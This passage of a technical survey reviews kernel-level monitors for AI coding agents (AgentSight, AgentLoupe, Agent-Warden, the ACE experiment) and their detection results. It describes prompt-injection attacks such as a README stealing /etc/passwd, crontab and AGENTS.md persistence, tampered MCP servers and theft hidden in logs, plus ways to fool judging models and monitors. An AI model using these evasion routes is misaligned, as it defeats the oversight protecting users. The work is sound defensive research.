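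Most of this is a fixed rate limit, since the cap stays at one new address a second. The dynamic part is the cut-off, which lowers the cap to zero in response to the length of the queue. If a worm tries *r* new addresses a second, the queue grows by *r* − 1 a second and reaches 100 after roughly

100 / (*r* − 1) seconds.

For *r* = 20 the formula gives 5.3 seconds, and Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4 with a test worm they had written. At two new addresses a second it gives 100 seconds, close to the 106 reported in Virus Bulletin (2003). The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, sooner than the formula predicts, after a quarter of a second and a single connection. At one new address a second or fewer, the queue never grows, so the throttle never cuts the machine off.

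A throttle protects other machines rather than the one it runs on, which can still be infected. In a network of 16 machines without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all of them in a little over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread at all.

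In a two-month trial with three users, described in Virus Bulletin, the virus throttle let about 98% of some 82,000 connections through without delay. The longest delay was five seconds and occurred once. According to the researchers, the users noticed nothing, and they suspect this is because people are used to network delays of this size. Three users is a very small sample, but the result fits the design, because a normal machine rarely has more than a few connections in the queue. The researchers name web crawlers, network scanners and DNS servers as exceptions, because these legitimately contact many machines quickly.

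### ebpH and the move to agents

pH was a patch for version 2.2 of the Linux kernel, so anyone who wanted it had to run a modified kernel. Findlay (2020), in *Host-Based Anomaly Detection with Extended BPF*, reimplemented it in eBPF under Somayaji's supervision. The result, *ebpH*, runs on ordinary kernels from version 5.8 if they have the necessary eBPF options. Its project page calls it a research system and makes no claims about how well it works.

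eBPF thus removes the practical obstacle to running pH next to an agent. The harder problem is the assumption that a program has stable habits. An agent's normal work includes writing new programs and running them. Suppose the agent working on the web shop in the previous section runs the tests on Monday, and on Tuesday writes a Python script that resizes product images. Both run in the same executable, `python3`, so pH would keep one profile for both. If that profile never settles, as happened with emacs, pH never delays anything that runs in Python. If it settles on Monday because the tests repeat the same calls thousands of times, pH may slow the image script on Tuesday for being new. And if the agent compiles a program of its own, that program is a new executable with an empty profile, so pH has nothing to compare it with.

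The ACE experiment later tested sequence models on agent traces, and AgentCgroup measured how much agent runs vary, but pH's own history is already discouraging. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, and bash was one of the programs that tended not to reach a stable profile. In the overflow attack, pH stopped updating the LFC carried over from sshd because bash had no finished profile, so the shell's 0.64-second delay became permanent.

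Familiar programs pose a different problem. `cat README.md` and `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` make the same system calls in the same order, so a method that ignores arguments cannot tell reading documentation from reading a private key. Forrest and colleagues' second assumption fails here too, because `cat` has no security hole and runs exactly as written. Prompt injection resembles the case they expected to miss, in which an intruder uses someone else's legitimate account. An adversary may also try to stay within a learned profile.

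Sequence profiles are better suited to programs an agent relies on that have fixed code and a narrow job, as the method assumes. An MCP server that only looks up weather forecasts should make system calls in patterns as regular as those of login or cron. If a tampered version also searched for keys and started other programs, the extra calls might well produce unfamiliar sequences. This is a conjecture from the results with old Unix programs.

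The throttle transfers more easily because it doesn't depend on which program makes a connection. It would quickly stop an agent that had started to scan a network. But its parameters suit office computers of 2003, and an agent researching on the web behaves much like a crawler. If such an agent opened 30 search results on 30 different sites at once, the last would wait nearly half a minute. An agent checking a website for dead links could fill the queue with 100 new addresses and lose its connection, just as a worm would. Sending out a stolen file, however, may take only one connection to a new server, which the throttle would delay by about a second.

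A delay may also affect an agent differently from a human attacker. Somayaji and Forrest hoped that long waits would frustrate an intruder, but a harness doesn't get frustrated, and the model may repeat the command after a timeout, as it may after a refusal. In the sshd overflow test, the attack code similarly retried the `execve` in an endless loop after pH refused it, and each attempt added three more anomalies.

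Delays are still useful because, as Somayaji and Forrest point out, pH could run a more computationally demanding analysis while an abnormal process waits. For agents, a language model outside the kernel could compare the pending operation with the user's request. pH's first delays would have to be longer for this to work. With a delay factor of 4, the first anomalous call waits 0.08 seconds, which is too short for a language model to make this comparison. Longer delays on later calls would not help if the first call had already deleted a directory.

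## Linking system calls to the model's instructions: AgentSight and its successors

pH judged a process by the order of its system calls and had no information about what anyone wanted the process to do. For an agent, part of that information exists in writing, because the user's request and the model's replies travel between the harness and the model's provider as text. A monitor that reads this text can compare it with the kernel's record. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight in 2025 to do this. Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe followed in September and October 2026, and both deal with delayed actions that AgentSight can't link to the agent.

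### Reading the model's traffic

The harness encrypts its traffic with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, so a monitor on the network can't read it. AgentSight attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in the encryption library. A program passes text to `SSL_write` to be encrypted and gets decrypted text from `SSL_read`, so the probes can copy both in readable form. The method requires no changes to the harness and works on closed-source agents.

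AgentSight first has to find these functions. According to the documentation by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code and Node.js programs contain their own copies of the encryption library, so probes on the system's copy catch nothing and AgentSight has to search each program. It can't trace the code editor Cursor this way, partly because Cursor's messages are not in the JSON text format AgentSight expects. Instead, it reads the session files that Cursor writes, so its record is no longer independent of the agent's own account.

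On the kernel side, other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events from the agent's process tree. The probes need root privileges, but the agent can run as an ordinary user.

### Linking an operation to a reply

AgentSight uses three rules to link an operation to one of the model's replies. The descent rule checks whether the process descends from the agent. The time rule checks whether the operation happened soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The argument rule checks whether the system call's arguments contain file names, web addresses or commands from the reply.

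Suppose the model replies with the command `make test`, and a tampered test file also reads a private key. The rules would give these results (an invented example):

| Operation | Descent | Time | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sh` starts with `make test`, after 0.04 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Python opens `tests/test_login.py`, after 2 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| Python opens `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, after 3 seconds | Yes | No | No |
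| A backup program opens a photo, after 0.2 seconds | No | Yes | No |

The filter removes the backup program's operation. The other three belong to the agent, and the process tree connects both of Python's file reads to `make test`. Both reads produce the same result, although one is a normal part of testing and the other is theft. The links show which command led to an operation, but something else has to judge whether the operation was appropriate.

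The links can also be wrong, so Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the three signals together establish causes definitively. If a harness runs several sub-agents at once, two replies may arrive within the same half second and lead to processes with the same ancestor. Only the arguments can then show which reply led to which process. Arguments are not fully reliable either, since quoting rules and shells can alter a command before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows, and classed 11,982 of them as exposed to such changes.

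Zheng and colleagues don't measure how often AgentSight links an operation to the wrong reply. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to match two logs of an agent's model requests by time, model name and number of tokens. They haven't measured its errors either, but they say this must be done before any analysis built on the matches can be trusted. The same should apply to any analysis built on AgentSight's links.

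*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that avoids the guesswork by recording an explicit link from each model call to the tool and operations that follow. It doesn't cover agents or other programs that run outside it. The later ACE experiment used a simpler method, running each session in its own container. This identifies the session behind each operation, but not the model reply that led to it.

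### A second model as judge

AgentSight turns the linked events into a structured log and sends it to a second language model told to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written analysis and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues chose a model over fixed rules to catch attacks that nobody had described in advance.

In the README attack, the user had asked the agent to clone and build a C project. The hidden prompt presented stealing `/etc/passwd` as a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the download of the web page to the connection that sent the file out, and merged them into 37. The judging model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

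The operations would be weak evidence without the user's request, since ordinary tools read `/etc/passwd` and builds often connect to servers to download packages. They are stronger evidence when the user has asked only for a C project to be built, because that task does not require uploading a password file.

The case of the agent that kept repeating a failed web search is less impressive, because counting repeated calls would also have caught the loop. AgentSight detected unusual consumption in the agent's calls to its model and passed the trace to the judging model. The judging model's explanation, which is useful to a developer, was that the agent kept sending the same error back to its own model and then running the same command. In another case, AgentSight followed six coding agents working on one project, and its 3,153 merged events showed that the agents were retrying because they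 had locked each other's files. This information is more likely to be missing from the agents' own logs.

These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it detects attacks or raises false alarms. The judging model recognised one staged attack. Measuring its detection rate would require running many different attacks, and measuring its false-alarm rate would require testing it on many harmless builds. A confidence score does not replace these tests, because the score can be high when the model's judgement is wrong.

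The judging model also works in the background while the agent continues, so its verdict will probably come too late to prevent a theft.

### AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the process

Neither process descent nor timing can link an action to the agent if the action happens later in an unrelated process, as in the crontab attack that Bao and colleagues describe. AgentSight's filter discards whatever the system's scheduler starts, and even without the filter, the one-hour delay is 7,200 times the longest time window. A longer window would link the agent to almost everything on the machine. The argument rule might still find the script's name in an old reply, but that wouldn't prove the file is the same, since another program may have replaced it.

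AgentLoupe keeps the link in the kernel. It reads the model traffic through probes on the encryption library, as AgentSight does. When the harness sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe creates a numbered label and attaches it to the thread that sent the prompt. (To recognise a prompt within eBPF's limits, it searches for a few keywords near the start of each message and leaves the full decoding to a program outside the kernel.) The label then spreads by fixed rules, which work as follows in the crontab attack:

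1. The agent starts a shell, which inherits the label.
2. The shell writes the script and the crontab entry, and AgentLoupe attaches the label to both files.
3. An hour later, the scheduler opens the crontab and picks up the label.
4. The scheduler starts a new shell, which inherits the label and runs the labelled script.
5. The new shell connects to the attacker, and AgentLoupe attaches the label to the connection.

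With AgentLoupe, an investigator can start from a suspicious connection and find the prompt that led to it, even if the agent exited long ago. AgentLoupe keeps its file labels in a table in kernel memory, so the files don't change.

Labels can spread too far, a problem that Bao and colleagues call dependency explosion. Under the rules above, the scheduler still carries the label after reading the crontab, so it could pass the label on to a harmless nightly backup. To limit the spread, AgentLoupe starts a new label for every independent prompt and records the old label that influenced it. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a process doesn't take on labels from a different session. Users can also exclude certain files or make labels expire.

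Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the crontab attack, it collected 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model and linked the later connection to the exchange that had produced the script. A judging model rated the threat at level 5 with a confidence of 0.95. The other attack used `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. In one session, the agent added an instruction to run a certain command in response to ordinary requests. In a later, independent session, the agent read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, and the judging model's confidence was 0.90.

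Bao and colleagues designed both attacks to include exactly the delays and unrelated processes that AgentLoupe can handle. They argue convincingly from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would fail on both attacks, but they did not report running it on either. They also acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread to the wrong processes or fail to reach the right ones.

### Agent-Warden: processes and files without prompts

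Cui and colleagues leave out the model's traffic altogether. Agent-Warden only records whether a process or file has a causal connection to the agent. Each has a marker that is 1 if there is a connection and 0 if there isn't, and the agent's own process starts at 1. If an event leads from *i* to *j*, the new marker of *j* is

*m*ⱼ ← *m*ⱼ ∨ *m*ᵢ

where ∨ means "or". The marker of *j* therefore becomes 1 if either marker was 1, and no event can set it back to 0. Four kinds of event pass a marker on:

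- A process starts another: the marker goes from parent to child.
- A process writes to a file: the marker goes from the process to the file.
- A process reads a file: the marker goes from the file to the process.
- A process ends: the marker goes from child to parent.

Agent-Warden attaches the marker to a file's inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, rather than its name, so renaming the file does not remove the marker.

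The rule for processes that exit covers short-lived helpers, but it also creates false connections, since a parent may ignore what its child did. If the original parent has already exited, Linux gives the child a new one, which may be systemd, the process that starts most services. Cui and colleagues mention that the marker may then go to systemd by mistake. If that happened, every service systemd started afterwards would count as connected to the agent.

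In a test by Cui and colleagues, a script started by the agent wrote and renamed a temporary file, which an unrelated program on the same machine later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two ways of storing markers and two machines, one Intel-type and one ARM. The link was missing from the records of Langfuse, which logs what an agent application reports about itself. Because Cui and colleagues wrote the script to produce a known chain, the test shows only that the rules work reliably in that situation. Agent-Warden isn't meant to identify attacks, since it has no access to what the user asked for.

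Agent-Warden misses data that passes through shared memory, pipes or network connections. It also loses a file's marker when the machine restarts or when the kernel drops the file's inode from memory to free space, so an attacker who can wait for a restart could break the trace. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in memory, so a restart erases them unless something saves them to disk. Neither system stops the action it traces, but labels can also be used to refuse operations, as in ActPlane, which enforces rules on agents in the kernel.

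### What the monitoring costs

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code with and without AgentSight, three times for each task. Bao and colleagues ran similar tasks five times each and also included AgentSight. The slowdowns were:

| Task | AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
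| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3% is the mean of the first column, 2.9%, and two of the three tasks exceed that mean. AgentLoupe has a high overhead when compiling because compiling involves many file operations, each of which may pass on a label. When Bao and colleagues switched off label passing, compiling took 0.1% less time than with no monitor, which can only be chance.

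All of these figures are very noisy because an agent may take a different number of steps on each run. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) timed agents ten times with and ten times without a different set of monitoring tools. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the median run was faster with monitoring. The standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median, and they calculated that they would need between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition to detect differences as small as those they observed. Three or five runs therefore can't distinguish an overhead of 3% from one of zero or 6%. Such small samples do suggest that monitoring isn't prohibitively slow, since agents spend much of their time waiting for the model.

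Cui and colleagues avoided this variation by leaving the model out of their benchmark, which runs 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. Over 90 rounds, Agent-Warden slowed the benchmark by 0.2% or 1.1% on the Intel-type machine, depending on how Agent-Warden stored the markers, and by 3.5% on the ARM machine. These figures are more precise but come from an artificial workload.

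### Private text in the record

Reading all model traffic creates a new collection of sensitive data. Zheng and colleagues warn that AgentSight's database can contain prompts, responses, file paths and message headers. A coding agent's prompts often include source code, and if the agent has read a file with a password, the password goes to the model and therefore into the database. By contrast, according to Elastic, a search and monitoring company, Claude Code's own activity reports are off until somebody turns them on, and even then they omit prompts and tool arguments by default. An earlier version of *gen ai events*, a convention from the monitoring software standard OpenTelemetry, also advises against capturing user input and model output by default.

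AgentSight stores its records on the user's own machine, where the harness usually keeps a transcript anyway, so the risk is a second copy of existing data. But local storage doesn't help much if the judging model runs at an outside provider, because AgentSight has to send it the trace. By default, the `record` command also saves the database in the current directory, which is often the project the agent is working on. Unless file permissions prevent it, an agent under prompt injection could read the database and find secrets from earlier sessions.

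The record can also expose information about the developer. Hou and colleagues point out that even counts of retries and costs per person could be used to rank or watch employees. They propose that developers must opt in and can withdraw, that raw transcripts be deleted after a set time, that managers receive figures only for groups above a minimum size, and that using the data to rank individuals be explicitly banned. These rules are sensible but depend on the employer's good faith, since whoever controls the machine can change the settings.

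Agent-Warden avoids most of this by not recording prompts, though file names can be revealing too. Without the prompts, its record can't show whether an action matched the request. An operator could compromise by keeping the kernel events for a long time and the model's text for only a few days. That would be enough to investigate a recent alarm, but not a crontab entry left by an agent that ran last month.

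### Errors and manipulation of the judging model

A language model that reads an attacker's text may follow instructions in it. The trace of the README attack can include the hidden prompt, and a more careful attacker could add a false claim for the judging model to read, such as that the upload is an approved diagnostic step. Bühler and colleagues raise this objection to model judges in general, and add that such judges give varying answers and miss details. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning could sway the judging model even when the agent's actions stayed the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists another error, where the judge misses wrong arguments in a tool call. That error would be serious here, because an argument may be the only difference between reading documentation and reading a private key.

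AgentSight is partly protected against this because its trace also contains kernel events, which the agent can't change by describing them differently. *Gaming the Judge* recommends this kind of check against observable evidence. AgentLoupe's judging model also has to name the events that support each finding, so a person can look them up. This helps people catch false alarms but not missed attacks, because if the model is persuaded not to raise an alarm, there is no finding to check.

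Fixed rules are much harder to fool with persuasive text. Bühler and colleagues applied rules to single system calls, such as opening a private key or connecting to a server that isn't on a list. They planted malicious instructions in a coding agent's guidance files, and the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18, with no false alarms in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour. This is better evidence than AgentSight's case studies, but with only 32 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

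All four misses came from the same attack, which added a malicious remote repository to the project's Git settings so that a later upload could send the code to the attacker. The change broke none of the rules because it stayed within the project and used no network connection. Adding a remote is normal if the user has asked for it. A judging model given the user's request might have detected that this one was not asked for, but Bühler and colleagues did not test such a model on these runs.

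## Which signals reveal misuse: the ACE experiment

The AgentSight and AgentLoupe tests included too few attacks to show which traces misuse usually leaves in the kernel's records, or how often ordinary work leaves the same ones. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), King, Zhang and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks and some without, and kept both the system calls and the agent's text for each. They used this collection, named ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence), to compare ten detectors.

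### Recording the sessions

Each session ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, in its own Docker container. The agent had three minutes to finish its task, though half the sessions took less than nine seconds. One strace process per container followed the agent's process tree and recorded 15 kinds of system call, such as `execve`, `openat`, `connect` and `sendto`, which sends data over a connection. It logged about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also saved the transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls, and the MCP servers' descriptions of their tools.

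To check that each trace contained only its own session's events, King and colleagues ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and put a different tag in each session's commands and file names. None of the 8,240 recorded events had another session's tag.

The attacks followed 17 threat models, each of which specified a route to the agent and, in most cases, a goal. In about half the sessions, the route was an MCP server. The researchers maliciously modified the code of 31 real servers for this purpose. In the other sessions, the malicious instructions were in a file, a web page, the agent's memory file, a retrieved document or the user's own prompt. All the credentials were fake, and a trap on the laboratory's network answered every outbound connection.

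King and colleagues sort the attacks into 12 kinds by what each attack does, regardless of how it arrives, so a shell command planted in a web page is the same kind as one planted in a file.

Planting an attack doesn't mean that it happens, since the agent may refuse or never use the altered tool. Each attack therefore has a rule that checks whether it took effect. For a credential theft, the rule might require that a process opened the credentials file and then sent data to the attacker's address. The rules divide the sessions as follows:

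| Session | Number | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No attack planted | 1,225 | Benign |
| Attack planted, but the agent never used the altered tool or text | 1,002 | Benign |
| Attack took effect | 1,358 | Malicious |
| Agent used the altered tool or text, but the rule found no effect | 396 | Left out |
| Attack of a kind that neither record can reveal | 66 | Benign |

The last row includes attacks that hide secrets in blank spaces or in the timing of calls. Counting these attacks as benign makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

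### The signals

From each trace, King and colleagues calculated 57 numbers, or features:

| Group | Features | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | 3 | Number of system calls, its logarithm, and how many different kinds of call occurred |
| Counts and rates | 42 | For each of 14 calls: how often it occurred, the logarithm of that, and its share of all calls |
| Pairs of calls | 8 | For example, writes compared with reads, or connections compared with sends |
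| Distinct objects | 4 | Number of different network addresses, external addresses, file paths, and paths under `/tmp` |

If a session has 3,500 calls and 7 of them are `execve`, its three `execve` features are the count (7), the logarithm log(1 + 7) ≈ 2.08, and the share of all calls, 7/3,500 = 0.2%. The share makes short and long sessions comparable, and the logarithm keeps a few very large counts from dominating.

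The pairs are meant to capture patterns that a single count would miss. The researchers say a high ratio of writes to reads is typical of data theft. Another feature is the smaller of the write and deletion counts, which is high only if a session has many of both, as when a program keeps writing files and deleting them.

None of these features includes file names, server addresses or the order of the calls, so renaming a file doesn't help an attacker. But, like pH, the features can't distinguish a private key from a README. The clearest sign of theft, a credential read followed by a send, is used to label the sessions but is not among the 57 features. A detector that uses these features has to infer theft from its effects on the counts.

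Another 29 features describe the application side: the length of the prompt, the number and length of the tool descriptions, the number of commanding phrases in them, the number of tool calls and errors, and the size of the results. Detectors built on language models received text instead. For the application side, they received the tool descriptions and the transcript. For the kernel side, they received a short summary that gave the count of each call and listed the addresses contacted and the files accessed under `/tmp`.

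### Scoring detectors with AUROC

Each detector gives a session a score, and a higher score means that the session is more likely to be malicious. AUROC is the probability that a random malicious session scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*s*ₘ > *s*ᵦ) + ½ P(*s*ₘ = *s*ᵦ)

where *s*ₘ is the malicious session's score and *s*ᵦ the benign one's. Suppose two malicious sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The malicious session has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. King and colleagues regard 0.75 as acceptable.

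The ACE experiment divided the data in two ways. In the ordinary split, every kind of attack appears in both the training and the test sessions. The harder test grouped the 12 kinds into seven families, withheld each family in turn from training, tested on it, and averaged the seven results. With application evidence, XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, scores 0.922 in the ordinary split and 0.703 on withheld families. The second score is more useful to an operator, who can't know what the next attack will look like.

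### Results on withheld attack families

| Detector | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (decision trees) | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained model for tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL (pretrained model for tables) | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B (language model with examples) | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
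| Qwen3-80B (language model with examples) | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B (language model with examples) | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (fine-tuned language model) | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fine-tuned language model) | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned language model) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

Adding kernel evidence to application evidence improved all ten detectors, with the 95% interval for each improvement above zero. Adding application evidence to kernel evidence clearly helped four detectors and clearly made Llama worse, while the other five results are compatible with no difference. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the standard error for XGBoost with kernel evidence is about 0.08.

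Llama's 0.922 is the best score, but it depends heavily on names. When King and colleagues replaced nearly all the addresses and `/tmp` file names in the test summaries with placeholders, Llama's score fell to 0.620. Part of that drop comes from the unfamiliar format, since Llama reached 0.759 when they also trained it on summaries with placeholders.

Names can be legitimate evidence, such as when a session contacts a strange destination. But one team wrote all the attacks in ACE, and a different attacker would choose different names. The reserved addresses that stood in for attackers' servers can explain only a small part of Llama's advantage, because a rule looking for them fired in under 3% of malicious sessions. The `/tmp` file names probably matter more. Without the names, Llama does about as well as XGBoost with its 57 numbers, so 0.75 is a better estimate than 0.922 of how well kernel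 counts alone can detect a new kind of attack.

The Qwen3 results suggest that monitors such as AgentSight, which use a general-purpose model as the judge, may need to give it more than a plain instruction. With a plain instruction and both kinds of evidence, the three Qwen3 models scored between 0.502 and 0.520, which is close to guessing. They reached the scores in the table only after the researchers added descriptions of attack types and 14 labelled examples. In a separate comparison, the models did worse with a complete log of every system call in order (an average of 0.583) than with the short summary (0.669).

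### Where each attack leaves evidence

The next table shows the ten detectors' average AUROC for each kind of attack. These figures come from the ordinary split, so they are higher than an operator should expect for unfamiliar attacks.

| Attack | Malicious sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command injection | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
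| Silent theft through logs | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Resource exhaustion | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Poisoning of audit logs | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's input format | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Retrieval injection | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Instructions to write something outside the task | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
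| Theft by redirecting network traffic | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Multi-stage persistence | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

In silent theft through logs, an altered tool does what the agent asked but also copies a secret into a log file. The transcript doesn't include the theft, so detection from application evidence is barely better than guessing (0.586). The extra file operations do reach the kernel, and detectors using kernel evidence average 0.976.

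Checking tool descriptions beforehand doesn't reliably detect altered MCP servers. Of 82 malicious changes to servers, 52 left the descriptions unchanged. Cisco's mcp-scanner, which searches the descriptions for suspicious phrases, flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions with altered servers and 16.3% of the others.

Retrieval injection produces the opposite result (0.906 with application evidence, 0.703 with kernel evidence). An attacker plants a false reference in a document, and the agent repeats it in its answer. The harm is entirely in the text. The agent still retrieves a document and replies, so its system calls are much the same as they would be without the attack.

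Preference manipulation is the only kind of attack for which neither type of evidence reaches 0.75 alone, but together they reach 0.834. Kernel evidence does better than application evidence at revealing tampering with a tool's input format. This is harder to explain, because the change is in the tool descriptions, where application evidence should reveal it. King and colleagues give no reason, but the altered servers may also have behaved differently in ways that affected the counts.

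Another test suggests that the contrast between text attacks and system attacks also holds for unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on the kernel summaries and tested it on attack families withheld from training. It scored 0.853 for credential theft and 0.997 for persistence, but only 0.606 for the family that contains retrieval injection, hidden instructions and manipulated preferences.

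### Similar medians, different extremes

A typical malicious session is indistinguishable from a typical benign one on most individual features. The table shows the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles, which are the values that 10% and 1% of sessions exceed. Each cell gives the benign value first and the malicious value second.

| Feature | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
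| Programs started (`execve`) | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| Processes created (`clone`) | 30 / 30 | 56 / 91 | 420 / 23,493 |
| Files opened (`openat`) | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |
| Connections (`connect`) | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| Sends (`sendto`) | 24 / 28 | 75 / 74 | 241 / 251 |
| External addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |
| Paths under `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |

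The medians match because most attacks are small compared with everything else in the trace. In an example from King and colleagues, a credential theft takes four calls: open the file, read it, connect and send. The harness and its tools make thousands of calls in any session. The very large values in the last column probably come from resource exhaustion, in which the agent runs a command in an endless loop or keeps fetching pages. Such attacks make up 8% of the malicious sessions, more than enough to fill the top 1%.

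A fixed cap on a single count would therefore do a poor job of separating malicious sessions from benign ones. A cap of 63 program starts per session would interrupt about 1% of benign sessions and between 1% and 10% of malicious ones, since nine in ten malicious sessions start 26 programs or fewer. For `sendto`, the call used to send stolen data out, the counts for the two groups hardly differ even at the extremes.

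Yet the detectors averaged 0.976 on silent theft through logs, even though it is not an extreme event. The percentiles cover one feature at a time and mix all the attacks together, whereas a detector can use combinations of features. Opening 700 files may be normal, and so may writing very little, but a session that does both could still be unusual. The ordinary split also makes the task easier, because each attack design has about ten malicious sessions, so a detector may be tested on an altered server whose other sessions were in its training data.

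King and colleagues also tested whether the order of the calls, the signal pH relied on, helps reveal misuse. A neural network that learned the usual order from benign sessions and flagged departures scored 0.517 on withheld families. Three other models trained on the individual calls scored between 0.553 and 0.578. The researchers conclude that the order adds nothing to the counts. The evidence supports this for models that must learn from a few thousand short, varied sessions, but order may still be useful in rules written by people. The researchers' own labelling rules look for a credential read followed by a send.

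### Falco's default rules

King and colleagues also applied Falco's default alert rules to the traces, except those that need other kinds of data. At least one rule fired in every session, benign or malicious. They then scored each session by the number of different rules that fired, which gave the AUROC of 0.572.

The rules are designed for a server that runs the same program for months, where a new shell or a read of `/etc/passwd` is a reason to investigate. Both are routine for Claude Code and the programs it runs. The rule against reading sensitive files fired in 100% of benign and malicious sessions, and the rule against unexpected shells fired in about 99% of each. A rule on connections to unusual ports was more useful, because it fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones.

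This result applies to the default rules and is little evidence of what an operator could achieve by adapting them. The rules that Bühler and colleagues wrote for coding agents did far better, though in a much smaller test.

### Doubts about the labels and the setting

The labels favour kernel evidence to some extent. Of the 141 attack designs, 70 have rules that check only system calls. If the rule couldn't detect an attack's effect in those calls, the session wasn't labelled malicious, and no detector lost points for missing the attack. To test how much this mattered, King and colleagues looked separately at 239 malicious sessions in which the main sign of the attack was at least partly in the text. On withheld families, the fine-tuned models and the two pretrained table models still did better with kernel evidence than with application evidence, so the labels can't explain the whole result.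 The decision trees did worse with kernel evidence, but only in the ordinary split.

The application evidence also lacks the user's opening prompt, which AgentSight compares with the agent's actions, in 29% of the sessions. In the sessions that have the prompt, Llama scores 0.735 with application evidence and 0.944 with kernel evidence, so the missing prompts don't explain the gap either.

The network trap also limits the results because it let every attempt to send data out succeed. A firewall on a real network might have refused some attempts and changed the pattern of calls. The experiment also did not include attackers who knew which features the detector used and adjusted their behaviour accordingly.

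Nearly everything in ACE comes from one model in one harness. To find out whether the results carry over, King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with Devstral 2, a model from the French company Mistral, in a small harness of their own. They trained or prompted each detector on ACE sessions with the same family of attack and tested it on the new agent:

| Detector | Evidence | AUROC on the new agent |
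|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel | 0.849 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 |

TabPFN had been the best non-language model on ACE. The researchers trace its failure to a single feature, the number of paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code always keeps temporary files there, so this number is never zero in ACE, but it is zero in 57% of the new sessions. A software update that moves Claude Code's temporary files could presumably cause the same failure, so an operator would have to retest the detector whenever the harness changes.

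The good scores also deserve some caution. Llama's average includes a perfect 1.000 on shell command injection and a poor 0.605 on credential theft. The new sessions contain only 13 attack designs, and one family has a single design. The test doesn't cover an unfamiliar attack on an unfamiliar agent, which an operator with a new product would face.

### Detectors that read only tool calls

Logging tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers is easier than recording system calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested detectors that had only such logs. The AUROC was 0.640 using the tools' names, the length of their replies and a number derived from the arguments. XGBoost reached 0.975 using numerical representations of the content of the arguments and replies.

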